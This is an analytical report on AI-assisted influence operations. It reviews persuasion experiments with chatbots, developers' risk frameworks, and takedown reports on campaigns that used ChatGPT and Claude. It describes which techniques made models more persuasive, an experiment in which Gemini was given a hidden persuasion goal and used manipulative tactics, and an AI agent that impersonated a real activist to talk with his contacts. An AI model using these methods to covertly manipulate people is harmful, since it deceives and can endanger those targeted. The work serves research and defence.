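Some operators don't need to know what their audience thinks. A unit that floods a conversation to make it unusable can see whether people have stopped talking, and a contractor that wants its contract renewed can see whether the client renews it. Evaluation isn't holding either of them back, and a rigorous study would mostly be a risk for the contractor because it could show that the campaign didn't work.

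Advertising is harder to reconcile with the evaluation view, because companies spend heavily on it despite measuring its effects poorly. An influence operation may also work without anyone being able to show it. Livieratos quotes the retailer John Wanamaker, who said that half of his advertising money was wasted and he didn't know which half, and adds that modern research sometimes puts the waste above 95%. He argues that if big companies can't track their effect precisely, armies certainly can't, and should accept this rather than keep promising better metrics.

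The comparison with advertising has limits. A shop that wastes half its advertising can still see whether its total sales cover the cost, and a large online advertiser can withhold adverts from a random million people and compare the results. A PSYOP unit usually can't do either. Advertisers may also prosper because people want their products, in which case their success would be weak evidence of how well unmeasured persuasion works.

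Livieratos and Mushtare disagree about whether the effect of an information operation can be isolated. Livieratos thinks that even an observer sitting in the enemy's command post couldn't tell how much of a delayed decision was due to the operation. Mushtare says that working out causes is difficult but "not unattainable" with careful design and data collected over years. They are partly discussing different problems. Livieratos's clearest example is one enemy commander in the middle of a war, while Mushtare is mostly concerned with long peacetime campaigns aimed at several audiences. Mushtare is probably right about those campaigns, since there is time to stagger them across districts and compare the districts.

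The most serious objection is that none of an operator's messages may work. Masick mentions the "Iron Law" of the sociologist Peter Rossi, who concluded from decades of studies that the expected net effect of a large social programme is zero. If the same is true of an operator's messages, a perfect evaluation would show that the operator should stop, which would save money but wouldn't persuade anyone. Evaluation is useful when some messages work much better than others, but the operators who most need to know whether theirs do are the ones who haven't measured. Evaluation could also show that the main problem is something else, such as nobody trusting the channel, which the operator would still have to fix.

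None of these critics describes a campaign that improved after it began measuring properly. The closest example is a much older test, in which Herz's team tried out its camp-orchestra leaflet on German prisoners without any large survey. Masick writes that many veteran evaluators came to prefer this kind of study, which is used to improve a programme while it is running, over studies used to judge it. Even a small sample can show that a leaflet is failing badly. If half of all soldiers would believe a leaflet, the chance that ten prisoners in a row reject it is about one in a thousand.

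## Whether AI messages persuade better, in experiments

Researchers can run the randomised comparison that operators in the field almost never manage to run. Many of these experiments now use AI, and they bear directly on the dispute between the production and targeting views.

If AI text persuades readers much more than human propaganda does, AI improves messages as well as producing more of them, and an operator gains even without new readers. If AI text is only as persuasive, the operator saves some wages but has the same effect on each reader. The experiments also test whether tailoring messages to individuals, which GoLaxy advertised, adds much.

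### GPT-3 against real propaganda

Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, ran an early test using six short articles that journalists and researchers had traced to covert campaigns, probably Iranian or Russian. For each one, they gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, a sentence or two stating the article's main point, plus three propaganda articles on other subjects as a guide to style. GPT-3 wrote three versions of each article.

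In December 2021, 8,221 American adults read articles on two of six topics and gave their opinions on all six. For each topic, the people who hadn't read about it served as the control group. One claim was that Western sanctions had caused a shortage of medical supplies in Syria, and another was that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the US border wall.

| What people read | Share who agreed with the claim |
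|---|---|
| Nothing on the topic | 24.4% |
| All the GPT-3 articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3 articles that actually made the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3 articles from a better-written prompt | 46.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| The best GPT-3 article on each topic, from the better prompt | 52.7% |

GPT-3 did slightly worse than the foreign propagandists. Two of its 18 articles missed the point, and once a person had thrown those out, the remaining gap was within the range of chance. So in 2021 AI could save a propagandist most of the writing without adding anything to the effect on a reader. (Wack and colleagues later found much the same with articles from a working Russian site.)

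The apparent exception in the bottom row is inflated. Goldstein and colleagues picked the best article on each topic after seeing how readers had responded, and some of those articles did well by luck. A propagandist would also need a survey to know which article to pick, so some of the five-point gain comes from evaluation.

All these effects are large partly because people answered right after reading, on subjects few of them had probably thought much about. GPT-3 is long obsolete, and Goldstein and colleagues expected newer models to do at least as well. Later experiments used conversations instead of articles.

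### Conversations

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments on AI persuasion so far. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 AI models. They rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The effect is the difference in average agreement, in points, between these people and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

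A typical conversation with GPT-4o moved people by about 10 points, compared with about 7 for a 200-word message from the same model. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained, or roughly 4 points.

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues published a companion study in *Nature* in December 2025. They recruited 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election and assigned each a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, according to Nature Asia's *Chatbots may influence voting intentions* (2025). They ran similar experiments around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland.

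Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that three rounds of messages raised support for the chatbot's candidate by 2 to 3 points in the American experiment. People who initially opposed the candidate moved more. About a third of the effect remained a month later. Vargiu and Nai put the effect of ordinary political advertising on vote choice at under one percentage point, so 2 to 3 points is a lot for an election campaign.

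Lin and colleagues also tested a chatbot on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, and the effect reached double digits. It was probably larger than in the presidential experiment because few Americans can have had a settled view on psychedelics, whereas they had been hearing about Trump for a decade. People living through a war have mostly heard a great deal about both sides, so a military operator should expect an effect closer to the presidential result.

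### What made the chatbots persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues varied the models, their training and their instructions, which lets them compare the gain from each change.

| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.5 |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence, compared with "be persuasive" | 2.3 |
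| Using a second model to choose the most persuasive reply, with open models | 2.3 |
| The same, with the leading commercial models | 0.6 |
| Giving the model personal information about the reader | 0.4 |

The gain from choosing among replies matters most for influence operations. The researchers trained a scoring model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which replies would change a person's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least a dozen replies and sent the one with the highest score. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, about the same as a much larger version of GPT-4o.

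This may help an operator with little money less than it seems to, because the researchers could train the scoring model only by asking tens of thousands of people for their opinions before and after a conversation. A covert operator sees likes, clicks and replies, and would probably train a model that is good at getting those. This gives some support to the evaluation view, since the improvement in the message depended on having measured the audience.

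Chatbots persuaded more when they made more checkable claims, by about 0.3 points per extra claim, and this accounted for most of the gains. Storytelling, moral appeals and the other techniques the researchers tried worked less well than presenting many facts.

Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to argue with facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that a chatbot combining all the methods that worked would move people by about 16 points, or 26 among those who initially disagreed. They also estimated that nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

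The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on both studies, told Science News, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth" (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). A model pushed to make more and more claims seems to run out of true ones. Lin and colleagues told their chatbots to stick to facts, but the chatbots still made errors, and those supporting right-wing candidates made more of them in all three countries.

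A nine-minute experiment won't measure the harm that inaccurate messages can later do to an armed force. For example, a villager who catches its radio station in one lie may ignore the station's next warning about a bomb.

### Tailoring the message

The bottom row of that table is the main evidence on personalisation. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three methods, ranging from telling the model what the person thought and why, to training it on data that included age, gender and party. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one point. A typical effect is 9 points, so personalisation made messages about 5% more persuasive.

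Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. But Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, cite a 2024 study by Sandra Matz and colleagues in which messages matched to a reader's psychological profile did significantly better. They suggest that the results may differ partly because the studies define personalisation differently.

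Before language models, an operator who wanted to tailor messages had to profile each person and write to them individually. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the basic constraint on the method. AI removes much of that work, but if tailoring adds half a point, making it easier doesn't change much.

The half-point figure probably understates the effect of tailoring, because even the chatbots without personal data could respond to what the person had just written. The experiments measured only what personal data added to that. The data was also limited to a few survey answers, and nobody knows whether months of private messages would help more.

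None of this counts against the targeting view, because an experiment that hands the chatbot a paid listener skips the problem of finding one.

### AI against skilled human persuaders

Uplift depends on how AI compares with the best people an operator could otherwise use. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with several kinds of human opponent. They gave the tougher ones time to prepare and prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they chose the topics themselves. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers.

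| Human persuaders | Effect, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the main experiments, no individual human persuader clearly beat the AI. Among people initially opposed to a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the group of human persuaders.

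The AI's lead came from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero.

This matters for covert operations because a fake account has to pass as a person. An account posing as a retired teacher in Ohio cannot plausibly answer a comment with 300 well-sourced words in under a second. Participants rated the slowed-down AI as more human-like, but an operator who wants that disguise gives up the AI's lead over the best human persuaders.

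But troll farm workers are presumably closer to the ordinary members of the public in the top row than to champion debaters. Those ordinary people moved participants by 4.7 points, and the slowed-down AI moved them about twice as far. The comparison is rough because it spans two of the experiments, but it is still the clearest experimental support for the production view, since it suggests that AI can write better comments than the people who now write them.

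The human persuaders had one handicap that troll farm workers wouldn't. To keep AI text out of the experiment, the researchers disabled copying and pasting, so people had to type every answer from scratch. A troll farm worker could paste from a file of prepared replies and fit more facts into each message.

The advantage also faded. In September 2026, the researchers followed up with 2,782 of the participants, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

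### Opinions and acts

Under military doctrine, influence operations should change behaviour, but nearly all the results so far concern opinions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested whether a chatbot could get people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, the 14,779 British participants had to go to a separate site and enter their name and email address. Talking to the chatbot raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second.

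Of the eight strategies, arguing with facts changed opinions most but got the fewest people to sign. Across versions of the chatbot, the researchers found no correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signing. The evidence for this is fairly thin, because with the 15 conditions in the first study, only a correlation above about 0.5 would have stood out from chance. All eight strategies raised signing by 16 to 24 points, so the choice of strategy mattered less than getting people into the conversation.

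They also found that opinions shifted mainly among people who had disagreed, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already agreed. This fits the record of surrender leaflets well. The safe-conduct pass worked on soldiers who already had reasons to leave but needed a way to do it, and leaflets attacking their beliefs did little.

A signature takes a minute and carries no danger, so the comparison has limits. Giving away money is a slightly harder test. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and had either an AI or a professional canvasser ask them to donate some of it to Save the Children. The canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by 21 pence. When the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, they detected no lasting effect from either.

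Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind had more mixed results. They ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, on public policy, personal finance and health. Some participants talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, and the others read a set of cards making one side's case. In each field the researchers measured two changes in belief and two in behaviour, such as signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus. The groups differed in all six tests of belief but in only two of the six tests of behaviour.

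Indian participants also responded differently from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. Most research on AI persuasion uses British or American volunteers, but most PSYOP is aimed at people from other countries.

### When few people read

How much of these effects would survive outside a survey depends on how many people complete each step between seeing a message and acting on it. In Chen and colleagues' paid trial on Meta, 0.885% of the people who saw the advert had a conversation with the chatbot. The table applies this share and the September 2026 follow-up results to 100,000 people. It simplifies by treating an average shift of one point as one person in a hundred changing their mind.

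| Out of 100,000 people who see the invitation | AI persuader | Human persuaders |
|---|---|---|
| Hold a conversation | 885 | 885 |
| Change their view straight away | 114 | 65 |
| Still hold the new view 5 to 10 months later | 17 | 4 |

If one in ten of those people then acted on their new view, as in the invented example at the start, the AI would have produced 11 acts immediately, compared with 6 for the human persuaders. Months later, the AI's figure would be about 2.

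Better persuasion still helps, since the AI changed 1.8 times as many minds as human persuaders did. An operator using human persuaders could match that by getting 1.6% of the audience to talk instead of 0.9%. Whether it is easier to persuade better or to get more people to talk depends on the operator, but a more persuasive chatbot can't change the minds of the large majority who never talk to it.

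The AI does have one advantage that the table leaves out, which is speed. At 14 minutes each, 885 conversations would take one person more than 200 hours, but an AI could hold them all in an afternoon. A campaign that reached 10 million people would need about ten full-time staff for a year if humans held the conversations.

An estimate for a small, immediate act, such as signing a petition, would be more reliable than one for a lasting change of mind. If the petition result applied to these 885 people, about 170 more of them would sign. But people who volunteer to discuss a cause with a stranger's chatbot may already have been planning to sign.

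### Conditions a real campaign lacks

Participants in these experiments are paid and usually see only one message. Neither AI nor human persuaders have to compete with a news feed, family, or the enemy's broadcasts. In a real election or war, the other side also tries to persuade people. Lin and colleagues found that the pro-Harris and pro-Trump chatbots both worked, so if both campaigns had reached the same voters, much of the effect would presumably have cancelled out.

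Most participants also had no reason to distrust the source. Knowing that the source is an AI seems to make little difference. Lin and colleagues' volunteers knew that an AI would try to persuade them, and their views still shifted. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports an experiment with 955 people in which a chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories equally well whether researchers introduced it as an AI or as a human expert.

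*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that ChatGPT became less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased. This is probably the closest of these experiments to an exposed covert operation, and it suggests that a foreign government's chatbot would lose some of its effect once people knew whose it was.

Most of these limits make real effects smaller than measured ones, but one could make them larger. The experiments involve strangers and a single sitting, while many people now talk to the same chatbot every day. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues say the effect of repeated conversations is an open question, because nobody has tested whether they would keep the persuasive effect from fading or increase it.

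### How developers treat the risk

AI companies had to decide whether to include persuasion among the dangers they test for before releasing a model. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, which evaluates AI models, counted twelve developers with published policies on severe risks. Two of the largest have moved in opposite directions on persuasion.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four risk categories, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and models acting on their own. Version 2, from April 2025, dropped persuasion. OpenAI said it would instead address it through its rules for model behavior, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Version 2 reserves its tracked categories for severe harms that are, among other things, new and either sudden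 or impossible to undo.

The September 2026 follow-up gives that reasoning some support, since most of the change in opinion faded within months. The reasoning is weaker for elections, because a campaign only needs its effect to last until polling day, and the result stands even if opinions later change back.

Google DeepMind added "harmful manipulation" to its framework five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own. Under the current version, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, adding to expected harm on a severe scale. The company calls the threshold exploratory. It recommends only moderately strict protection against theft of such a model, because the harm would build up slowly and society could defend itself by other means.

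The company tested Gemini 3 Pro against this threshold before release. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), 421 British participants talked to a model instructed to persuade them and 189 read flashcards. Gemini 3 Pro beat the flashcards on most measures, but it fell far short of the level that would trigger an alert and was not significantly better than the previous model, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

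The last finding is weaker than it sounds. By the sample-size formula in the previous section, a study of this size could at best reliably detect a difference of about ten points between the two models. Hackenburg and colleagues found a gap of 3.5 points between two versions of GPT-4o, which this study would probably have missed. The later studies by Akbulut and colleagues tested the same model on far more people (10,101), but compared it with the cards and not with an older model.

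They also counted manipulative tactics in the policy conversations, such as appeals to fear or guilt. The model used them in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to, and in 8.8% when it had only a hidden goal. Yet the two versions were equally effective at changing views on policy. A company that only counted tactics in transcripts would repeat the old PSYOP mistake of reporting a measure of performance as a measure of effectiveness. Google DeepMind instead bases its judgement mainly on what participants believed and did afterwards.

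### Whether a persuasion test measures uplift

Google DeepMind defines its threshold relative to a world without generative AI, which is close to the right baseline for measuring uplift. But the flashcards are a weak substitute for that world, because an intelligence service without a chatbot would use paid writers. The experiments with debaters and canvassers are much closer to the right comparison. In those, the AI led by about 4 to 6 points at first, and months later it led all the human persuaders taken together by 1.5 points.

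Any test that pays people to read messages also skips the stage of reaching people, where most operations lose their audience. If that stage is the main constraint, a model could exceed an alarming persuasion threshold and still add little to an actual campaign. Persuasion tests can also understate how much a model helps. Agents that open accounts, translate and keep a thousand personas consistent could help an operator a great deal without being any more persuasive.

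OpenAI avoids some of this by watching for misuse, because its investigators see operations as they happen, including whether anyone responds. But they can see only operations that use OpenAI's products. The Iranian and Chinese operators who made news in 2026 ran open models on their own machines, and Hackenburg and colleagues showed that an open model small enough to run on a laptop could be made as persuasive as GPT-4o.

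## What company takedown reports show about AI-assisted campaigns

Takedown reports describe influence operations that companies have removed from their services. Unlike persuasion experiments, whose participants have agreed to read the material, these reports cover campaigns that had to find their own readers. Social media platforms publish them, and AI companies now do too, though the two kinds of company see different parts of an operation.

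An AI company sees the operators' prompts and drafts, and often their plans and reports to superiors, sometimes before they have published anything. It loses sight of the content after publication. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that its visibility ends once an operation goes live, and that it then relies on public research and other companies' data. A social media platform sees the accounts, their logins, their followers and their views, but it usually can't tell which posts a model wrote. Google owns both a model and YouTube, so it could in principle follow a post from prompt to viewer, but it can't see whether the viewer changed their mind.

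No AI company sees all of a campaign's production either, because operators use models from more than one company. Anthropic found a campaign in Kenya after OpenAI passed on a tip about an operator who had returned to ChatGPT after an earlier ban. In October 2025 OpenAI found a link between an operation that Anthropic had exposed and one that OpenAI had shut down the year before. A Bangladeshi operator had Claude write image descriptions, presumably for use in another model, since Claude can't generate images. One company's report therefore gives only a minimum for AI's role in a campaign, and adding up the companies' cases may count the same people twice.

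### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI and Anthropic can't see an operation's effects, so they rate how far it spread. Both use the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo published through the Brookings Institution in 2020, before he joined OpenAI.

| Category | What analysts have to find |
|---|---|
| One | The content stays in one community on one platform |
| Two | It spreads to other communities on one platform, or appears on several platforms without leaving the communities where the operators posted it |
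| Three | It appears on several platforms and spreads to real users on more than one |
| Four | Mainstream media outside social media pick it up |
| Five | Politicians, celebrities or other prominent people repeat it |
| Six | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or it calls for violence |

Analysts can apply the scale quickly from public evidence, without a survey or the operator's cooperation. It is also a better guide than the number of posts, because it reflects what other people did with the content.

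By the standard of American military doctrine, the Breakout Scale mostly measures performance, because Categories One to Five are degrees of exposure. Only Category Six can require anyone to act. Even then, analysts don't need a baseline, so a policy change would count even if the government was about to make it anyway. A call for violence also qualifies, even if everyone ignores it.

Two hypothetical campaigns show how much a campaign's spread can differ from its effect. In the first, an operator joins a single Facebook group and persuades 5,000 members to stay at home on election day. Votes are secret and nobody outside the group notices, so the campaign gets a rating of One. In the second, a film star shares a clumsy forgery to mock it, and her followers also find it ridiculous. An analyst who counts her post as amplification rates that campaign Five.

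Unlike an MOE, the scale also ignores who the audience was, so a story aimed at Peru gets the same credit for spreading in Poland. (That example is real, and it appears below.)

### The rated operations

The table lists the operations in Anthropic's September 2026 report and in OpenAI's reports from June to October 2026, with the highest ratings first.

| Operation | Reported by | What AI did | Output | Category |
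|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dark Clark", Russians targeting Latin America | OpenAI | Mostly internal reports; some forged documents and audio scripts | A front research centre with real staff; planted stories | Five |
| Radio campaign in the Central African Republic, run by a Russian speaker | Anthropic | Scripts, posts, staff contracts, scores for staff, forged documents | Daily material for a radio station | Four |
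| "Bogus Bylines", Iran: articles | OpenAI | Polished articles and pitches to editors | Almost 100 articles | Four |
| Three Iranian state propaganda bodies | Anthropic | Plans, manuals, personas, posts in six languages | Posts on channels close to the Revolutionary Guards | Three |
| Operator working for UAE officials | Anthropic | Briefings, files on politicians, testimony for the UN | About 300 fake influencer accounts | Three |
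| One person in rural Bangladesh | Anthropic | Invented news, in fixed batches | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories | Three |
| International Burke Institute, a think tank promoted from Russia | OpenAI | Social media posts about the institute | Posts on five platforms | Three (lower end) |
| LKM Company, a French advertising agency | Anthropic | Wrote and rewrote news articles | 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites | Two |
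| BBS Bilisim, an Istanbul company targeting Malaysia | Anthropic | Built software to target voters and run fake accounts | About 1,000 fake accounts and a fake news site | Two |
| Network tied to an exiled Iranian opposition group, the MEK | Anthropic | Impersonated an activist, profiled people, wrote posts | Private conversations; posts and broadcasts | Two |
| "Bogus Bylines": comments | OpenAI | Wrote comments in English and Persian | Batches of comments | Two |
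| One person in Kenya | Anthropic | Wrote tweets made to look spontaneous | Batches of 50 tweets | One |
| Four Russian state media workers | Anthropic | Articles, captions and broadcast scripts | Published and broadcast items | None given |
| Two Chinese groups posting about AI and tariffs | OpenAI | Comments and images | Social media posts | None given |

The French agency published about 90 times as many articles as the Iranian writers placed, but was rated two categories lower. It ran roughly 70 sites disguised as local newsrooms in about 20 languages, with 70 matching X accounts and more than 250 fake commenters to share the links. It took whichever political side the client was paying for, so the same news story could be slanted left on one site and right on another. Hardly any of this drew a response from real people, which may be partly because Anthropic stopped the operation early.

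Some of the Malaysian platform's audience was fake. Users could set how many artificial views each target should get, and someone asked for a million on the prime minister's account. The dashboard then recorded millions of views and likes, which would look like success to a client but which Anthropic couldn't verify.

The ratings are less uniform than they look in the table. Anthropic gave the Bangladeshi operator a Three but found no evidence that the operator's videos had reached anyone beyond the channels that carried them, which seems to fit Nimmo's definition of a Two. It also gave the UAE operation a Three, citing its presence on several platforms, which alone would only justify a Two. OpenAI gave the Burke Institute a Three as well, but cited some signs of a real audience.

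The scale is harder to apply to broadcasting. The MEK network had its own satellite television and shortwave radio and was rated a Two, while the Russian campaign in the Central African Republic used a radio station that Russians had founded and was rated a Four. Other local outlets also carried the Russian material, which may explain the higher rating. Nimmo designed the scale for operations that begin on social media and may break into the press, so it fits poorly when the operator already owns a station.

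None of the five operations in OpenAI's first report, *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (May 2024), scored above Two, and none relied on AI-generated content alone, according to Michigan Public (2024). The October 2026 cases were OpenAI's first at Four and Five, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western* (2026). The details of these two cases suggest that the higher ratings have a cause other than a large improvement in AI's ability to spread propaganda.

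### "Dark Clark"

The Russian operators of Dark Clark mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America, and also tried to influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), they used ChatGPT mostly to write up their work for unidentified superiors, and less often to make fake material.

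In one of those write-ups, the operators reported that in May 2026 they had sent schools in Lima emails that appeared to come from the regional education authority. The emails told the schools to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, who led a movement for Ukrainian independence before and during the Second World War. Many Poles revile Bandera because his followers sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian newspaper covered such an event at one school, and a Polish site then ran a story about it. In response, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning people who profess support for Bandera from entering.

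That response earned the operation a Five. The newspaper's story confirms that a school held an event, but the claim that the forged email caused it seems to rest largely on the operators' own account. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI warned that these operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so their claims "cannot be taken at face value". Leaked files show that the Social Design Agency did the same. OpenAI nonetheless treats the Lima event as a Russian fake. It is probably right, since a forged address at a named office is an unusually specific detail to make up.

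Even if the email worked exactly as the operators said, the politician was in Poland, outside the campaign's Latin American target audience, and very likely disliked Bandera's admirers already. A military assessor would have started by measuring whether Peruvians think any worse of Ukraine, which nobody has done.

AI seems to have contributed little to the result, since a person could have written that email in a few minutes. But the operators also used ChatGPT for fake "leaked" documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of the false claims spread far enough to provoke fact-checks and official denials (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). A denial is decent evidence that somebody noticed the claim, which is why Allied leaflet writers watched for German rebuttals in 1944.

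The most elaborate part of the operation used very little AI. The operators ran a "Social Research Center", supposedly devoted to India's ties with Latin America, through an invented woman called Mia Clark. The centre employed real people in the region, who apparently did their research in good faith without knowing who was behind it. They produced much of what it published. OpenAI compared the centre to a fake news outlet that Russians ran in 2020, before language models were good enough to help.

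OpenAI also found signs of a connection to Politology, a Russian organisation that reportedly took over influence work from the late Yevgeny Prigozhin, who owned the Wagner mercenary group and backed the Internet Research Agency. Anthropic traced the Central African radio campaign to Politology too. If both companies are right, one organisation accounts for two of the three ratings of Four or higher. Its people already had years of practice at planting stories abroad, and AI saved them some writing time.

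Using AI may also have ended the Russian operation. Darren Linvill of Clemson University told NPR that the Russians were using AI as a shortcut, as many people do, and that it helped get them caught. OpenAI found the Burke Institute's website in a similar way, by following AI-written promotional posts to it. Of 36 articles OpenAI sampled there, 34 were copied from elsewhere. Uplift can be negative if the company that owns the AI tool has a record of the whole campaign.

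### "Bogus Bylines"

The Iranian case is the best evidence in these reports that AI can help an operator reach readers. Its operators invented seven journalists and pitched articles about the US-Iran conflict to small and medium-sized publications. They prompted ChatGPT in Persian to polish the English articles and draft the emails to editors. About a dozen outlets published the articles between July 2025 and October 2026. One of the seven, "Ervin B. Hoskins", appeared in a small Florida newspaper (Mina 2026, *Iran's Borrowed Faces*).

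The same operators also had ChatGPT write social media comments, which drew few likes, views or replies. OpenAI rated the articles Four and the comments Two. The comparison isn't clean, because a long article is a different kind of content from a comment and the comments also covered other subjects. But the operators and the company supplying the models were the same in both cases, so it holds more constant than any other comparison in these reports, and it favours the view that the channel matters most.

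But fluent writing may be what gets an article published. Linvill thinks an Iranian operation would have struggled a few years ago to write English that legitimate outlets would accept. Almost 100 articles in fifteen months is fewer than seven a month, which one freelancer could manage, so the operators weren't short of volume. They seem to have lacked someone who could write like an American columnist. ChatGPT filled that gap, and if its fluency is what persuaded editors, it improved distribution as well as production.

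How much AI helped depends on how strict the editors were. Daily Kos, an American progressive site, told NPR that one persona had posted in its community section. Anyone can join that section and staff do not review posts before publication, so the persona did not need polished writing to get published. Middle East Monitor, a British site, ran at least 21 of the articles under four of the invented names, and an outlet that wants commentary critical of American policy may forgive some awkward phrasing. Invented freelancers also got published before chatbots could write articles. CounterPunch, a left-wing American magazine, found in 2017 that it had run several pieces by an "Alice Donovan", a name that US prosecutors later listed among the false identities of Russian military intelligence.

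OpenAI could test this, since it presumably has both the drafts operators first submitted and the polished versions. It could show editors one or the other without saying which, and count how many of each they accept.

None of the reports gives the number of people who read the articles. One outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, but only a fraction of any outlet's followers read a given opinion piece. The readers of a site like Middle East Monitor may also have opposed the war already.

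### Channels the operators already had

Most of the other campaigns with a real audience also got it from somewhere else. The one in the Central African Republic used Radio Lengo Songo, which the Wagner Group created and funded in 2017, according to the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner. The campaign's coordinator used Claude to write material for the station and pushed for text that would not read as machine-written. The coordinator also had Claude score the staff's articles against criteria that included politics and recommend whom to fire. This system evaluated the journalists' loyalty, and Anthropic mentions nothing comparable for listeners.

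The four Russian state media workers had even less trouble with distribution. One wrote captions and voiceover scripts for live television, and at least one item went on air. The reach of the written work varied, and a Telegram post that matched Claude's text had about 2,000 views. Anthropic says each worker produced far more with AI than they could have alone, though it gives no figure and doesn't know what share of the outlets' material was made this way. That is uplift in output at an organisation that already had an audience. One of the Iranian state operations paid for promotion on more than 100 channels on Iranian platforms, some of them tied to the Revolutionary Guards.

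The MEK case is different, and the Breakout Scale probably underrates it. Operators impersonated a real activist by copying his Telegram account. An AI agent read about 8,400 of his posts to learn his style, then held live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realize they were not talking to him. The operators also used about 52,000 messages to compile psychological files on dozens of people in Iran, which is close to what GoLaxy advertised.

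In this case AI did much of the outreach, but it relied on trust that a person had built over years. A private chat with a supposed friend never "breaks out", so it adds nothing to the rating, though it may well persuade better than a broadcast. It could also endanger the contacts, since the network was sorting people inside Iran by arrest history and other criteria. Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone changed their mind.

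In the UAE case, the intended audience was the UN Human Rights Council. An operator wrote testimony for two named speakers and kept any mention of the UAE out of it. In its summary of trends, Anthropic describes ghost-written testimony as delivered in a live session, but in its account of this case it says it can't confirm that the testimony reached its audience. Whether it did could change the rating by a category or more.

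Anthropic and OpenAI both conclude that campaigns reach the most people when established media carry them. Anthropic found that campaigns distributed by state media had the widest real audiences, and OpenAI found across more than 30 operations that those placing stories in real outlets tend to reach more people than those relying on fake accounts. I think they are right, but the Breakout Scale can't prove it because it rates an operation a Four for getting into the mainstream media, so operations with that coverage rank higher by definition. A fair test needs numbers of readers or listeners, which the companies rarely have for outlets they don't own.

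### The view from the platforms

Researchers who work from published posts have mostly reached similar conclusions. Graphika, which helped expose the covert American accounts described in *Unheard Voice*, reviewed nine active operations in *Cheap Tricks* (2025), including some it linked to Russia and China. All nine had adopted generative AI, and much of the output was what Graphika called "slop", crude material that drew little engagement. Reviews like this tend to overstate how bad AI propaganda is, because analysts find clumsy material more easily than good material.

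Meta has the better view of delivery, and the Iranian network with nearly 80,000 followers that it removed in 2026 remains the exception to the general pattern of failure. Meta doesn't rate the network on the Breakout Scale, but it does publish follower counts. These give more information about reach than a Breakout Scale category does, though they don't show who the followers were.

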